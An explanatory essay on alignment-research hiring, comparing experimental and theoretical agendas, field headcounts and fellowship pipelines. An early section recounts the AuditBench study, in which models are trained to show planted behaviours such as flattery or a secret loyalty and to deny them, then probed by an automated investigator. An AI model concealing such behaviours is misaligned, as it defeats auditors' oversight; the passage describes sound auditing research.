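# Machine-learning engineers, theorists and which alignment agendas can hire

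## Two kinds of alignment work and the skills they need

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, describes the goal as training models to be helpful and honest, since powerful models that tried to manipulate or deceive people could cause harm. Researchers pursue this through agendas, which are lines of research that each have their own problem, methods and people. Arb Research's yearly catalogue, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, lists dozens of agendas, from filtering the text that models learn from to developing a theory of what a concept is.

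Most agendas lean towards either experimental or theoretical work. Experimental work involves training, testing or inspecting real AI models, and it depends on machine-learning engineers, who can build and run the software for training and testing models. Theoretical work mainly produces definitions, proofs or conceptual arguments. Theorists are people whom organisations hire mainly to do this kind of mathematical or philosophical research.

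### A week of experiments

Suppose a team wants to know how well an automated investigator can uncover a behaviour that a model has been trained to show and to deny. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 test models built for this purpose, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An imagined week on such a project, using the paper's steps and quantities, might go like this.

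On Monday the team prepares the training data. It can have a language model act out the behaviour in 3,000 conversations and mix these with 3,000 ordinary ones, or it can generate 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the target model showed the behaviour. It uses either set to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on top of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. On Tuesday the team checks whether the model shows the behaviour across 50 scenarios and whether it admits to the behaviour when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often did admit it, which made them poor stand-ins for a model that hides something competently, so they trained the models again on transcripts with the admissions rewritten.

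The team spends the middle of the week on the investigator's tools. One tool lets the investigator write the first words of the target's answer, and another reads the target's internal activity. Every tool has settings to tune, and a full investigation for each setting would cost too much. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore set aside 12 of the models and used a cheap automatic check of whether a tool's output held any clue to the planted behaviour. On Friday the team starts the full runs. The investigator, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the target and makes ten guesses, and another model grades them. At 16 runs per target, each tool needs 896 runs.

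With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty lowered it to 22.3%. A quick check of a tool's clues may not show whether the tool helps the investigator. Tools that surfaced good clues on their own often made little difference, because the investigator underused them or failed to turn the clues into a guess.

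The steps of this work determine the skills it needs. In its job advert for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, Anthropic asks for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering and some experience of empirical AI research. It interviews candidates in Python. Experience with language models, large shared codebases or Kubernetes (software that runs jobs across many machines) is a bonus. A bachelor's degree or equivalent experience is enough. Researchers use a computing cluster, standard machine-learning libraries and other language models that write the data and grade the answers. They usually discover a bug or a bad idea within hours or days.

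### A week of proofs

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they reason, decide and pursue goals. One of its questions is whether an agent that does well at many different tasks must have a model of its world. This matters for safety because anyone who could extract the model could use it to predict what the agent will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that such an agent must have a model if it sees the full state of its world and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026) removed both conditions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

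A robot pushing a sticky door illustrates the idea behind the proof. The door opens on 70% of pushes, but an observer doesn't know this. The observer offers the robot a choice of two goals. It can step left first and then have the door open on at most *k* of ten pushes, or step right first and have it open on more than *k*. A competent robot chooses the likelier goal. At *k* = 6, "more than six" has a probability of 0.65, so the robot steps right. At *k* = 7, "at most seven" has a probability of 0.62, so it steps left. From the switch at seven out of ten, the observer estimates the door's probability of opening as 0.7. By repeating this for every situation and action, the observer recovers the whole table of the world's probabilities. With *n* pushes instead of ten, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*.

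The trick seems to fail for a robot that sometimes acts at random, because a single step to the left no longer proves anything. A theorist with a week to spend on this might use Monday to go through the original proof line by line, looking for where it needs a predictable agent, and Tuesday to work on a toy world. Cifuentes uses one with five positions in a row, where a step left or right can fail.

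By Wednesday there is a candidate argument. An agent is δ-optimal if its chance of success at every goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ at 0.1, a robot that tosses a coin at *k* = 6 falls short, because it succeeds half the time and the definition requires at least 0.9 × 0.65, or 0.585. So the robot has to favour the right, and the frequencies of its steps reveal the switch after all. On Thursday a colleague asks where the argument fails. It works only if δ is below one half and the likelier goal's probability exceeds one half by more than δ/(2(1 − δ)), about 0.056 here. Friday is spent writing that up, together with a looser error bound than the one for predictable agents.

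A real result takes longer. Cifuentes works with Dovetail, a small agent foundations group. Dovetail's call for fellows, which closed in September 2025, offered a related extension of the theorem as a sample project (Dovetail 2025), and Cifuentes dated the paper February 2026. Dovetail estimates that newcomers need about six weeks to get up to speed and that results seem to take more than ten. A colleague can refute a false lemma in an afternoon, but finding out whether a definition captures what people are worried about is much harder and may take years.

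Dovetail looks for "mathematical maturity", meaning readiness for research at the level of graduate mathematics, and will take an undergraduate who has it. The group works with probability, information theory and dynamical systems, and none of its research involves machine learning as such. Kosoy set a higher bar in *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, which asked for a record of original, non-trivial theorems, and typically a PhD, for a project on the mathematics of intelligent agents. This kind of work needs little equipment. A visitor who spent two weeks at ARC recalled in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that the daily work involved arguing with colleagues at a whiteboard over combinatorics problems. In a 2023 advert, ARC described researchers who mostly worked alone and saw an adviser perhaps twice a week.

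### Work that is both

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, includes both kinds of work. Much of it is experimental, like the tools in *AuditBench* that read a model's internal activity, but ARC approaches it mathematically. ARC starts from the problem that sampling cannot rule out very rare disasters. A million harmless test runs suggest a failure rate below about one in a million, but even a rate that low could mean many failures if billions of people use the model for years. ARC wants to calculate the rate from the model's weights instead. It conjectures that for any network design, some calculation of this kind does at least as well as sampling, averaged over random networks of that design. It already has an algorithm that beats sampling on simple networks.

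These theorists also run experiments. According to *Low probability estimation*, an account of a talk on the project, the team first found that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling, then turned to theory on simpler networks. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve its algorithms. Richens and colleagues tested their theorem on trained agents and recovered accurate world models even from agents that strongly violated the theorem's assumptions about competence.

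Timaeus, a group of about 20 people, applies singular learning theory to alignment. The theory describes mathematically how learning works in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings give the same behaviour. In one hiring round, Timaeus (2026) looked for an experimentalist, a theorist, a specialist in statistical sampling and an engineer. It wanted the theorist to connect formal results to empirical predictions, and the experimentalist to know enough theory to follow the research.

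Sources classify such people differently. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, lists ARC's researchers under both interpretability and theory in *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, while the *Shallow review* puts ARC's kind of work under theory alone. Sorting people by what they mainly produce settles most cases. ARC mainly produces algorithms and mathematical arguments, so its work is theoretical even though its subject is interpretability.

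MATS also has its own terms for types of researcher, which yams, Jones and colleagues set out in 2024. An iterator runs experiments quickly within an existing agenda. A connector creates new agendas by joining concepts to experiments. An amplifier makes other researchers more productive, as the research managers at MATS do. Iterators and connectors do not correspond exactly to engineers and theorists. Yams and colleagues list machine-learning engineers separately from iterators, who also need a sense of which experiment to run next, and they add that most connectors can design and run experiments themselves. Somebody who only proves theorems has no obvious place in the scheme, so evidence about the demand for connectors is at best indirect evidence about the demand for theorists.

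### How many people a team can hire

Skills alone do not fix the size of an agenda. For a single team in a single hiring round, a simple rule gives the number of hires:

hires = the smallest of (funded posts, qualified and willing applicants, places that supervisors can fill)

Whichever of the three runs out first limits hiring. Supervision is one of them because, as hiring managers told MATS in late 2025, a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors well, even when there is money to hire more.

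In a hypothetical example, an experimental team has 30 good applicants and money for eight posts, but only three senior researchers, who can each supervise two hires. A theory team has nine good applicants and two posts, and can supervise four hires.

| Invented case | Funded posts | Applicants | Supervised places | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental team | 8 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| The same, with 20 more applicants | 8 | 50 | 6 | 6 |
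| The same, with one more supervisor | 8 | 30 | 8 | 8 |
| Theory team | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| The same, with twice the applicants | 2 | 18 | 4 | 2 |
| The same, with one more post | 3 | 9 | 4 | 3 |

The number of posts limits the theory team's size, so retraining nine more mathematicians for it would add nobody to its staff. The team might choose two better people from the longer list of applicants, which is worth something. In a real case, Kosoy's advert could lead to only one hire, however many mathematicians applied, because the grant paid for one researcher.

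The rule has to be applied to each team separately, or at least to each agenda. Together, the two invented teams have ten posts, 39 applicants and ten supervised places, enough for ten hires, but they hire only eight people because the experimental team cannot use the theory team's spare supervisors. Totals for the whole field can hide shortages in the same way.

It also describes only one point in time, and the three quantities affect each other over time. Students are less likely to train for jobs that hardly exist, a funder may create a post for an outstanding applicant, and this year's hires become supervisors later. An agenda that is short of posts for long enough may well end up short of applicants and supervisors too.

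### What "scarce" can mean

People often say that alignment research has plenty of engineers but too few theorists. They may mean that too few people can do theoretical work, that too few of those who can are interested, or that too few organisations will pay for it. A lack of ability or interest reduces the number of qualified, willing applicants. Training might help with ability, while a lack of interest calls for persuasion or better pay. If the shortage is of posts, capable mathematicians would be competing for one or two places on each team, and retraining more physicists would only add to the competition.

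The word "abundant" has the same problem. The world has many software engineers, but we can't infer from this how many can run a good alignment experiment, want to do it for a living, and can find a senior researcher with time to supervise them. Testing the claim that engineers are abundant and theorists scarce requires identifying what limits hiring in each agenda.

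## How alignment researchers are divided among agendas

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published by Stephen McAleese in September 2025, put technical AI safety at about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs), and policy, governance and advocacy at about 500 more. Technical AI safety is slightly broader than alignment because it also includes work such as protecting AI systems from hackers.

McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations. For each one, he looked at its website, staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then settled on a number he called an intuitive guess. He also gave each organisation a single label, such as "interpretability" or "agent foundations".

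His first version had 70 technical organisations, with 620 FTEs at those still active. A reader then noticed that Apart Research, which runs short research sprints, appeared twice, with 10 FTEs and again with 40. McAleese replaced the two rows with one of 30, and the active total fell to 604. Adding up the rows of the corrected table gives this division:

| McAleese's label | Active FTEs | Share |
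|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31.5% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20.2% |
| Evals (tests of what models can and tend to do) | 100 | 16.6% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 13.6% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 4.8% |
| AI security | 21 | 3.5% |
| AI control (containing models that may be hostile) | 11 | 1.8% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | 1.8% |
| Interdisciplinary | 10 | 1.7% |
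| Agent foundations | 8 | 1.3% |
| Theoretical AI safety research (ARC) | 4 | 0.7% |
| Six smaller labels | 16 | 2.6% |

Of the eight people in agent foundations, five work at Dovetail, two at CORAL (which pursues Kosoy's agenda) and one at Orthogonal. Interpretability has about 15 times as many people. With ARC's four, the two theoretical labels total 12 FTEs, or 2.0% (1.9% of the original 620). McAleese estimated that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) alone had ten FTEs in agent foundations, but he lists its research team as closed in 2024.

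### A more generous count of theorists

The two labels exclude Timaeus (8 FTEs) and Simplex (2), which McAleese counts as interpretability although both build on mathematical theories. Including them gives 8 + 4 + 8 + 2 = 22 FTEs, or 3.6%.

A broader definition would add 23 FTEs, for a total of 45, or 7.5%. Vincent Conitzer's group (8) works on game theory for AI systems, and Softmax (3) studies how to align many agents at once. ACS (5) and PIBBSS (5) are the two interdisciplinary groups. ARIA, a British government research agency, has one FTE under "provably safe AI", and Steven Byrnes works alone on a theory of how brains produce social instincts.

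That count overstates the number of theorists at these groups by including everyone, even the engineers and experimentalists at Timaeus. But it leaves out theorists at large organisations, because each organisation has only one label. McAleese puts all 50 FTEs at the UK's AI Security Institute under evals, yet *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that 5–10 FTEs, largely the institute's staff, work on proofs that a safety method would work given enough data and training. Google DeepMind's 30 are all labelled "miscellaneous", though they presumably include some of the people who use causal models to study agents, such as Richens. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* put that agenda at 1–10 FTEs. Adding the top of both ranges raises the total to 65, or about 11%. It is hard to get a much higher figure from McAleese's table without counting ordinary experimental work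 as theory.

Giving each organisation a single label also distorts the interpretability figure. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count towards it, but the 2025 *Shallow review* lists 13 safety teams at the company, only one of which is called interpretability. If none of the 40 worked on interpretability, its share would fall from 20% to 14%. The true figure for the organisations in the table is probably between the two, unless many interpretability researchers work at organisations with other labels.

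### Who is missing

The total is almost certainly too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, told McAleese that ten FTEs was far too few for his own centre and put the number at about 18. The corrected table still lists ten. He also argued that the method counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who do the same work without the label. He thought many Chinese groups were missing as well. Another reader believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while McAleese listed 30.

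Another reader tried to estimate how many researchers McAleese's count misses. In 2022 McAleese thought that fewer than 50 people did technical safety research in 2016, but his new figures put the number for that year above 100. The reader reasoned that if each new count keeps finding people who had already been in the field for years, the true current number may be 50–100% higher than the latest count. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a change in his model, so the reader's estimate is rough.

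If the real field had 1,208 FTEs, twice the number in McAleese's table, and none of the missing 604 worked on agent foundations, its share would drop to 0.7%. For the share to reach 5%, about 52 of them, or roughly one in 12, would have to work on it. University machine-learning groups are unlikely to supply anything like that proportion. Independent theorists are a more likely source, since a list of organisations tends to miss people who live on personal grants. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on a theory of why different minds might arrive at the same concepts, appear in both editions of the *Shallow review* but not in McAleese's table. There may be a dozen or two others like them, but fifty seems too many.

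### A check against the Shallow Reviews

The *Shallow reviews* estimate how many people work on each agenda, wherever those people are employed. This avoids giving each organisation a single label. However, according to *Methodology*, the 2025 edition's account of its methods, the same people and work can appear under several agendas, so the figures do not add up to a headcount. They are also rough, because the reviewers used public information, were mostly not specialists, and spent about one hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025.

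For the mathematical groups, the three sets of estimates compare as follows.

| Group or agenda | 2024 review | McAleese, 2025 | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Dovetail | 2 | 5 | no figure |
| ARC's theory | 1–10 | 4 | 1–10 |
| Wentworth and Lorell's agenda | 1–10 | not listed | 1–10 |
| Simplex | 1–10 | 2 | 10–50 (wider area) |
| Timaeus | 10+ | 8 | 10–50 (wider area) |

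The estimates agree about as well as guesses of this kind can, except for Timaeus, which had about 20 people by its 2026 hiring round. Either McAleese's estimate of eight was too low or the group grew quickly afterwards.

In the 2025 edition, the entries under "theory" that have a figure add up to 14–73 FTEs. The agent foundations entry has no figure, though it lists eight people, most of them from Dovetail. The interpretability entries add up to 384–934. That is about four theorists for every 100 people in interpretability using the low ends, and about eight using the high ends. McAleese's table gives ten, counting ARC. Both methods give a gap of at least ten to one, which is reassuring because they have different faults.

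The absolute numbers agree much less well. Even the reviewers' low estimate for interpretability is three times McAleese's 122, partly because they included academics and partly because they counted some people more than once. Such figures can also be loose. The reviewers put their largest category, routine post-training (adjusting a model's behaviour after its main training), at "1000+" FTEs in 2024 and ">500" in 2025, and it is very unlikely that half of those people left.

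Conference papers provide a check that extends into 2026. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. It classed 2,328 as AI safety, of which 657 (28%) were on interpretability and 27 (1.2%) on agent foundations. The agent-foundations share is close to McAleese's 1.3%, but the match may be luck, because this count covers papers rather than researchers and much agent-foundations work is posted on forums and never goes to a conference.

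### Growth

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to his data for 2010–2025 and found that technical FTEs grew by about 21% a year and organisations by 24%. *Methodology* also puts the field's growth at around 20% a year. McAleese's earlier count of about 300 technical FTEs in 2022 implies faster growth, at 26% a year, to reach 604 three years later. But some of that increase must come from a more thorough search, since the new list includes organisations that already existed in 2022.

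The 21% figure is also flawed, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the day it was founded. His model therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. It implies that the field had about 50 people in 2015, but a reader who remembered the field then thought it had at most 30, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Overcounting the early years makes the estimated growth too slow. The assumption also means that the fitted growth comes entirely from new organisations. When an existing team doubles in size, the model raises its headcount for every year since it was founded, so the hiring never appears as growth.

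Safety papers accepted at the three conferences have increased much faster than 21% a year, from 370 in 2024 to 744 in 2025. Most of the recent ones come from outside the organisations that McAleese tried to list. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. This supports the complaint about missing academics and suggests that the field is growing fastest among the researchers whom a list of safety organisations is most likely to miss.

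Whether theoretical work has grown is much less clear. The theory entries in the 2024 *Shallow review* add up to about 13–76 FTEs, compared with 14–73 a year later, excluding work on cooperation and one agenda that had turned experimental. The reviewers changed their categories between the two reviews and gave most theory agendas the same range of 1–10, so a team could grow from two people to nine without changing the total. Dovetail seems to have grown, but the three people it added by these estimates do not make up for the ten lost at MIRI. Agent foundations appears to have stayed tiny while the field around it roughly doubled.

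### What a small share can mean

The 1.3% figure doesn't prove that theorists are scarce, because a low headcount could reflect a shortage of posts or a shortage of applicants. Agent foundations may also have only eight FTEs because funders judged the work unlikely to help and chose not to fund more of it. In that case, someone would have to change the funders' minds or accept that they were right.

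Funding figures do not settle the matter either. The 2024 *Shallow review* found $60,000 of publicly announced funding for Dovetail over 2023–24, or $30,000 per FTE for two FTEs. For Redwood Research, an experimental group that works on AI control, it found about $6.4 million for nine FTEs, or roughly $710,000 each. Some difference is expected, because announced grants are only part of what groups receive and experiments need computing power that proofs don't. But a gap of more than 20 to one is large, and it might mean either that funders turned theorists down or that few theorists asked for more.

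No agenda has a naturally right share of researchers. When readers compared the field with other large efforts, McAleese offered the Apollo programme, with about 400,000 people, and the law of gravitation, with only Newton, as two extremes. Eight good people might be nearly enough for agent foundations if its work is more like Newton's, but eight is far too few if its problems can be divided among many teams. Deciding between these explanations takes evidence about vacancies, applicants and funders' reasons. Much more of this evidence exists for experimental agendas, which hire far more people.

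## Why experimental agendas find staff more easily

Experimental alignment work was itself short of staff a few years ago. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was capable enough to show early versions of problems that researchers expected in later systems, so they could now run experiments on those problems. But the experiments needed custom software of hundreds of thousands of lines or more, and few people in the field had worked on anything that size.

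In November 2021 Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting the company's safety work, and that several other organisations felt the same. He said that anyone who could add a feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work should apply at once, provided they had thought carefully about where AI was heading. Experience with machine-learning research was only a bonus. Jones wrote that every engineer then at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before moving into AI safety.

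The software industry already employed many people who could pass this test. If the field could persuade some of them to move, it didn't have to train engineers from scratch.

### What employers want

In early 2024 yams and colleagues interviewed 31 people for MATS, including senior researchers, funders and heads of organisations. They ranked what each type of organisation most wanted:

| Type of organisation | First need | Second need |
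|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Small technical groups (under 10 FTEs) | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Growing technical groups (10–30 FTEs) | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Iterators, who run the experiments, were the first or second hiring priority everywhere. The large companies had long backlogs of experiments to run. Small groups had usually formed around one founder's idea and needed people to test it, so they had little use for a second connector with an agenda of their own. As a group approached 20 people, it started to need amplifiers to manage them. Many interviewees asked for something like 50 iterators, ten amplifiers and one or two connectors.

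These rankings describe what existing teams would hire, which may not be what alignment research most needs. One reader compared asking these teams how many connectors they want to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The interviews are also better evidence about experimental agendas than about other agendas, because MATS defined the field in a way that favoured theory with a strong basis in experiments.

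A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disagreed with the first row of the table. They said the team's most important vacancy was for a manager, and that research engineers mattered more than the ranking suggested, because one of the team's main papers would have been impossible without them. Yams replied that a research engineer is a kind of iterator, and that one manager lets a team hire five to ten more people. If so, a team needs far fewer managers than iterators, but failing to find a manager sets it back much more than failing to find an iterator.

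MATS carried out 23 more interviews in late 2025 and summarised its impressions without counting answers. Employers still preferred iterators, although most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. MATS also distinguished more clearly than before between research and production engineering jobs at the leading AI companies. Researchers try out new safety methods, and production engineers put those methods into the company's products, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Production work takes senior engineering skills that usually come from years in industry, and nobody can practise it outside these companies. The companies mostly fill these posts by transferring their own engineers.

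For research posts, the main shortage was of senior people who could supervise others. Teams with no time to train anyone look for people who can work almost alone from the first day. To judge this, they rely above all on having worked with the candidate or on a trusted colleague's word, and give much less weight to credentials, interviews and even publications. A few larger organisations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

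### One engineer's route

A software engineer with a bachelor's degree and three years in a commercial job probably doesn't need another degree to move into alignment research. Of the MATS alumni who answered a 2024 MATS survey, 40% had no degree higher than a bachelor's. The engineer could apply for jobs directly, as Jones urged, but many people now take a short course and then a fellowship first.

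ARENA runs a machine-learning course for AI safety in London. MATS and Anthropic each run a mentored fellowship. The terms and results below come from the programmes themselves, except the stipend for Anthropic's fellows, which comes from *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a University of Chicago notice for students.

| Programme | Length | Support | Intake | Offers | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
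| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 5 weeks | Travel, food and housing | 27 started, 26 finished | 5–6% of 571 applicants | 6 had safety jobs to go to |
| MATS | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month from January 2027, plus housing, meals and travel | 126 offers for summer 2026 | 5.7% of 2,203 applicants | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week in the US | Over 200 since early 2025 | Not stated | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic |

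Participants at ARENA spend most of their time programming in pairs. The optional first week covers neural networks. The rest of the course covers interpretability, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and tests of language models, and includes a short project. Participants rated their skill with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, at 4.3 out of 10 before the course and 7.0 after it. They guessed that learning all the material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks. Self-ratings measure confidence at least as much as ability, and one participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work.

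She would be an unusual participant, since only one of the 26 people who finished was working as a software engineer on joining. Eight were doctoral students and another eight already had AI safety work or fellowships. The job figures are also weak evidence that the course helps people find work, because all six participants with a safety job lined up had secured it before the course began. Six others were still in hiring processes, two of which came about through the course. ARENA collected these answers on the last day, so later results could well be better.

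The next step, MATS, is hard to get into. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, a first screen removed about 200 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, and scoring on research, technical and other skills cut the number to 804. Mentors then ranked 189 of them, and 126 got offers. Of the 1,683 applicants who chose the empirical track, 107 (6.4%) got an offer, compared with 36 of the 687 (5.2%) who chose theory. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of those 36 may have gone to experimental projects. The tracks differ much more clearly in their number of places than in the odds of an offer. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 37 mentors or groups under empirical research for winter 2027 and six under theory, four of which also appear in the empirical list.

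A MATS participant who does well can apply to continue for another six to twelve months at $7,680 a month, and MATS approves more than 80% of applications. The extension matters because some employers think three months is too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who only works well under close supervision.

### How many fellows stay

In its call for summer 2026, MATS reported that about 80% of its earlier alumni worked in AI safety. It now gives a figure of 75% for everyone who took part before 2026. The two figures cover different groups, and the newest alumni have had less time to find a job, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean placement has worsened.

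Both figures are hard to interpret. The 2024 survey similarly found 78% of respondents in alignment work, but only 49% had a job or internship in it. The other 29% were doing independent research, which can mean living on a stable grant or on a few months of savings. Also, only 46% of alumni from the first four programmes replied. If none of the others were working on alignment, the true share was about 36%. That is an extreme assumption, but people who had left the field had less reason to answer.

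Even a perfect count wouldn't measure the counterfactual effect, the difference between what fellows did and what they would have done without the programme. People who apply to MATS already want to work in AI safety, and some would have found a way in anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes, argues that nobody has evaluated any of them properly, though cheap studies of past participants are possible. The 63 people on the waiting list for summer 2026 would make a natural comparison group for MATS.

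Anthropic's fellowship has a more direct link to jobs. Anthropic planned its pilot for 10–15 fellows and has since taken more than 200. Mentors pitch projects, and each fellow chooses one and tries to publish something from it within the four months. Over 65% have done so. If most of the 200 have now finished, the 35% who joined the company full-time come to perhaps 60 or 70 people, compared with the 40 safety FTEs that McAleese counted there in 2025. Some might have joined anyway, but Anthropic watched each person work for four months before deciding, and hiring managers told MATS they trusted that kind of evidence most.

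### Why the supply grows quickly

The number of people trying to follow this route has risen fast. Completed applications to MATS rose from 878 for winter 2024–25 to 2,210 for summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. MATS introduced a central review of applications for the summer 2026 round, which may have encouraged more people to apply. But applications to ARENA also rose between its two 2026 courses, from roughly 370 to 571.

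Growth of this kind is possible because other institutions do most of the training. Universities and software companies would teach people to program and run experiments even if alignment research didn't exist. Yams and colleagues found that iterators had almost always proved themselves in another field first. An outsider might still need six months or more to learn the specifics of AI safety, but a doctorate takes much longer. A newcomer with proven technical ability, a problem to work on and some support can become useful fairly soon, though developing the judgement to lead a team may take years.

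Experimental projects also give quick feedback. An ARENA participant finishes a small project in a week, and a MATS fellow can have a paper after a few months. Newcomers find out early whether the work suits them, and employers have finished work to look at.

Short tests are also supposed to help, because they let an organisation compare hundreds of strangers cheaply. Yams and colleagues argued that such tests make iterators easy to identify, and that if two people get the same score on CodeSignal, a commercial programming test, the one who finished sooner is the stronger iterator. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, MATS's analysis of three of its cohorts, found that scores did predict who got in. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70–78% of the time. But among the 57 to 71 fellows per cohort who had both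 a score and a rating from their mentor, the two were almost unrelated. The rank correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, where zero means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

Programming skill may still matter. Mentors rated only the people who got in, most of whom presumably programmed well enough, and anyone admitted with a low score probably had some other strength that reviewers noticed. Both effects would hide a real link between test scores and ratings. The test may screen out people who can't do the work without helping to choose among those who can.

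Other parts of the application do only somewhat better. MATS (2026) found that everything in an application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. With selection this noisy, many applicants just below the cutoff would probably have done about as well as those just above it. That adds to the supply of capable juniors, but employers can't find the best ones with an afternoon's test. They have to work with people for weeks or months, which takes up the time of senior researchers, who are already in short supply. Some employers MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many people as a three-month fellowship, though with some loss of research.

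### What commercial AI work pays

Engineers can move easily into alignment research, but also out of it. ARENA teaches skills that are just as useful for building AI products, so it selects people partly on how likely they are to pursue safety work.

Alignment research can pay very well. Anthropic has advertised a job for an alignment research engineer in London with a base salary of £250,000 to £270,000, plus company shares. It recruits for its commercial teams from much the same pool, so a strong engineer can probably earn about as much building AI systems. Any safety organisation that wants to hire such an engineer has to match that salary or find one willing to accept less.

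The steps before the job pay much less. A fellow at Anthropic in London gets £2,310 a week, or about £120,000 a year pro rata, which is less than half the engineer's base salary. A MATS stipend comes to $76,800 a year pro rata, though MATS also covers housing and meals. For a student, either is a good offer. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. But a 40-year-old engineer with a mortgage and a senior post at a technology company would give up most of her income for several months, with no guarantee of a job afterwards, to compete with people who have much less to lose. She might also fall behind in her own field. One former machine-learning engineer told MATS that staying in the old job, with its harder engineering problems, would plausibly have made them a better engineer.

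Few MATS fellows seem to use the training as a way into ordinary AI development. Only one of the 72 respondents in 2024 (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable. MATS later learned of two more, and two of the three were on teams that did the main training of Anthropic's models. These numbers are reassuring about junior people already committed to safety, but they leave out senior engineers who saw the stipend and never applied. Commercial pay probably hurts recruitment most among those engineers.

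### Abundant juniors, scarce seniors

A spring 2026 estimate put completions of technical AI safety fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500, three or four times the number of people McAleese counted in the whole technical field the year before. The number of individuals is smaller, because some people do more than one fellowship. About a fifth had done so in an earlier tally of 647 alumni.

Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so MATS is relatively easy to enter. These rates exaggerate how many people are rejected everywhere, since the same applicants try several programmes. Someone who applied to five, with an independent 3% chance at each, would have a 14% chance of at least one offer. In practice the chances aren't independent, and strong candidates get several offers while weak ones get none. Many fellowships also take fewer people than they have room for, so their organisers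 evidently don't regard every applicant as a potential researcher. A large number of applications therefore doesn't mean that many qualified people are available.

The fellows who finish are a better measure, and they far outnumber the likely new posts. If McAleese's 604 FTEs grew by 21% in a year, that would add about 127 posts. Both the 604 and the 21% are probably too low, but even a field twice as large that grew by 50% a year would add only about 600 posts, enough for fewer than a third of 2,000 graduates. Some graduates already have jobs or will return to a degree, and others will work independently, but it's hard to see how most of the rest could find research posts within a year.

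Employing 2,000 new researchers would take more managers as well as more money for posts. At one manager for every five to ten hires, they would need 200 to 400 new managers, or between a third and two-thirds of everyone McAleese counted. Fellowships also use up a lot of senior time. In each cohort, MATS pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, most of whom have their own research to do. Today's juniors will eventually be able to supervise others, but probably not for several years.

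Junior engineers who can run experiments under supervision can fairly be called abundant. They will work for modest pay, and their numbers have risen within a year or two of a rise in demand. They vary in ability, and nobody has a quick way to identify the best, but a team with money and a supervisor who has time should have little trouble filling a junior post.

The production teams at AI companies need senior engineers with years of experience on large systems, and a 12-week fellowship can't provide that experience. The short courses may also be drawing fewer experienced engineers than before. In ARENA's early 2026 course, seven of the 29 participants had more than a year of professional software engineering experience, compared with four of 26 in the next course. The numbers are small, but ARENA describes a shift from mid-career engineers towards people with academic backgrounds. Passing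 Jones's 2021 test would probably still get an experienced engineer an interview. If that engineer could also supervise five juniors, a team with enough money could make six hires instead of one.

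## Why few people are hired for mathematical and philosophical work

Funding limits how many people a theory team can hire. But a shortage of outstanding theorists could explain why there are so few posts, since funders might pay for more if they often met such people who couldn't find one. In December 2024 John Wentworth, one of the theorists missing from McAleese's table, argued that few people have enough skill for the hardest problems.

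### A physics postdoc's level of skill

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) claims that most alignment researchers avoid the problems that matter most. He thinks this is partly because people who attempt those problems get few results and give up, and partly because most newcomers lack the technical skill to start on them.

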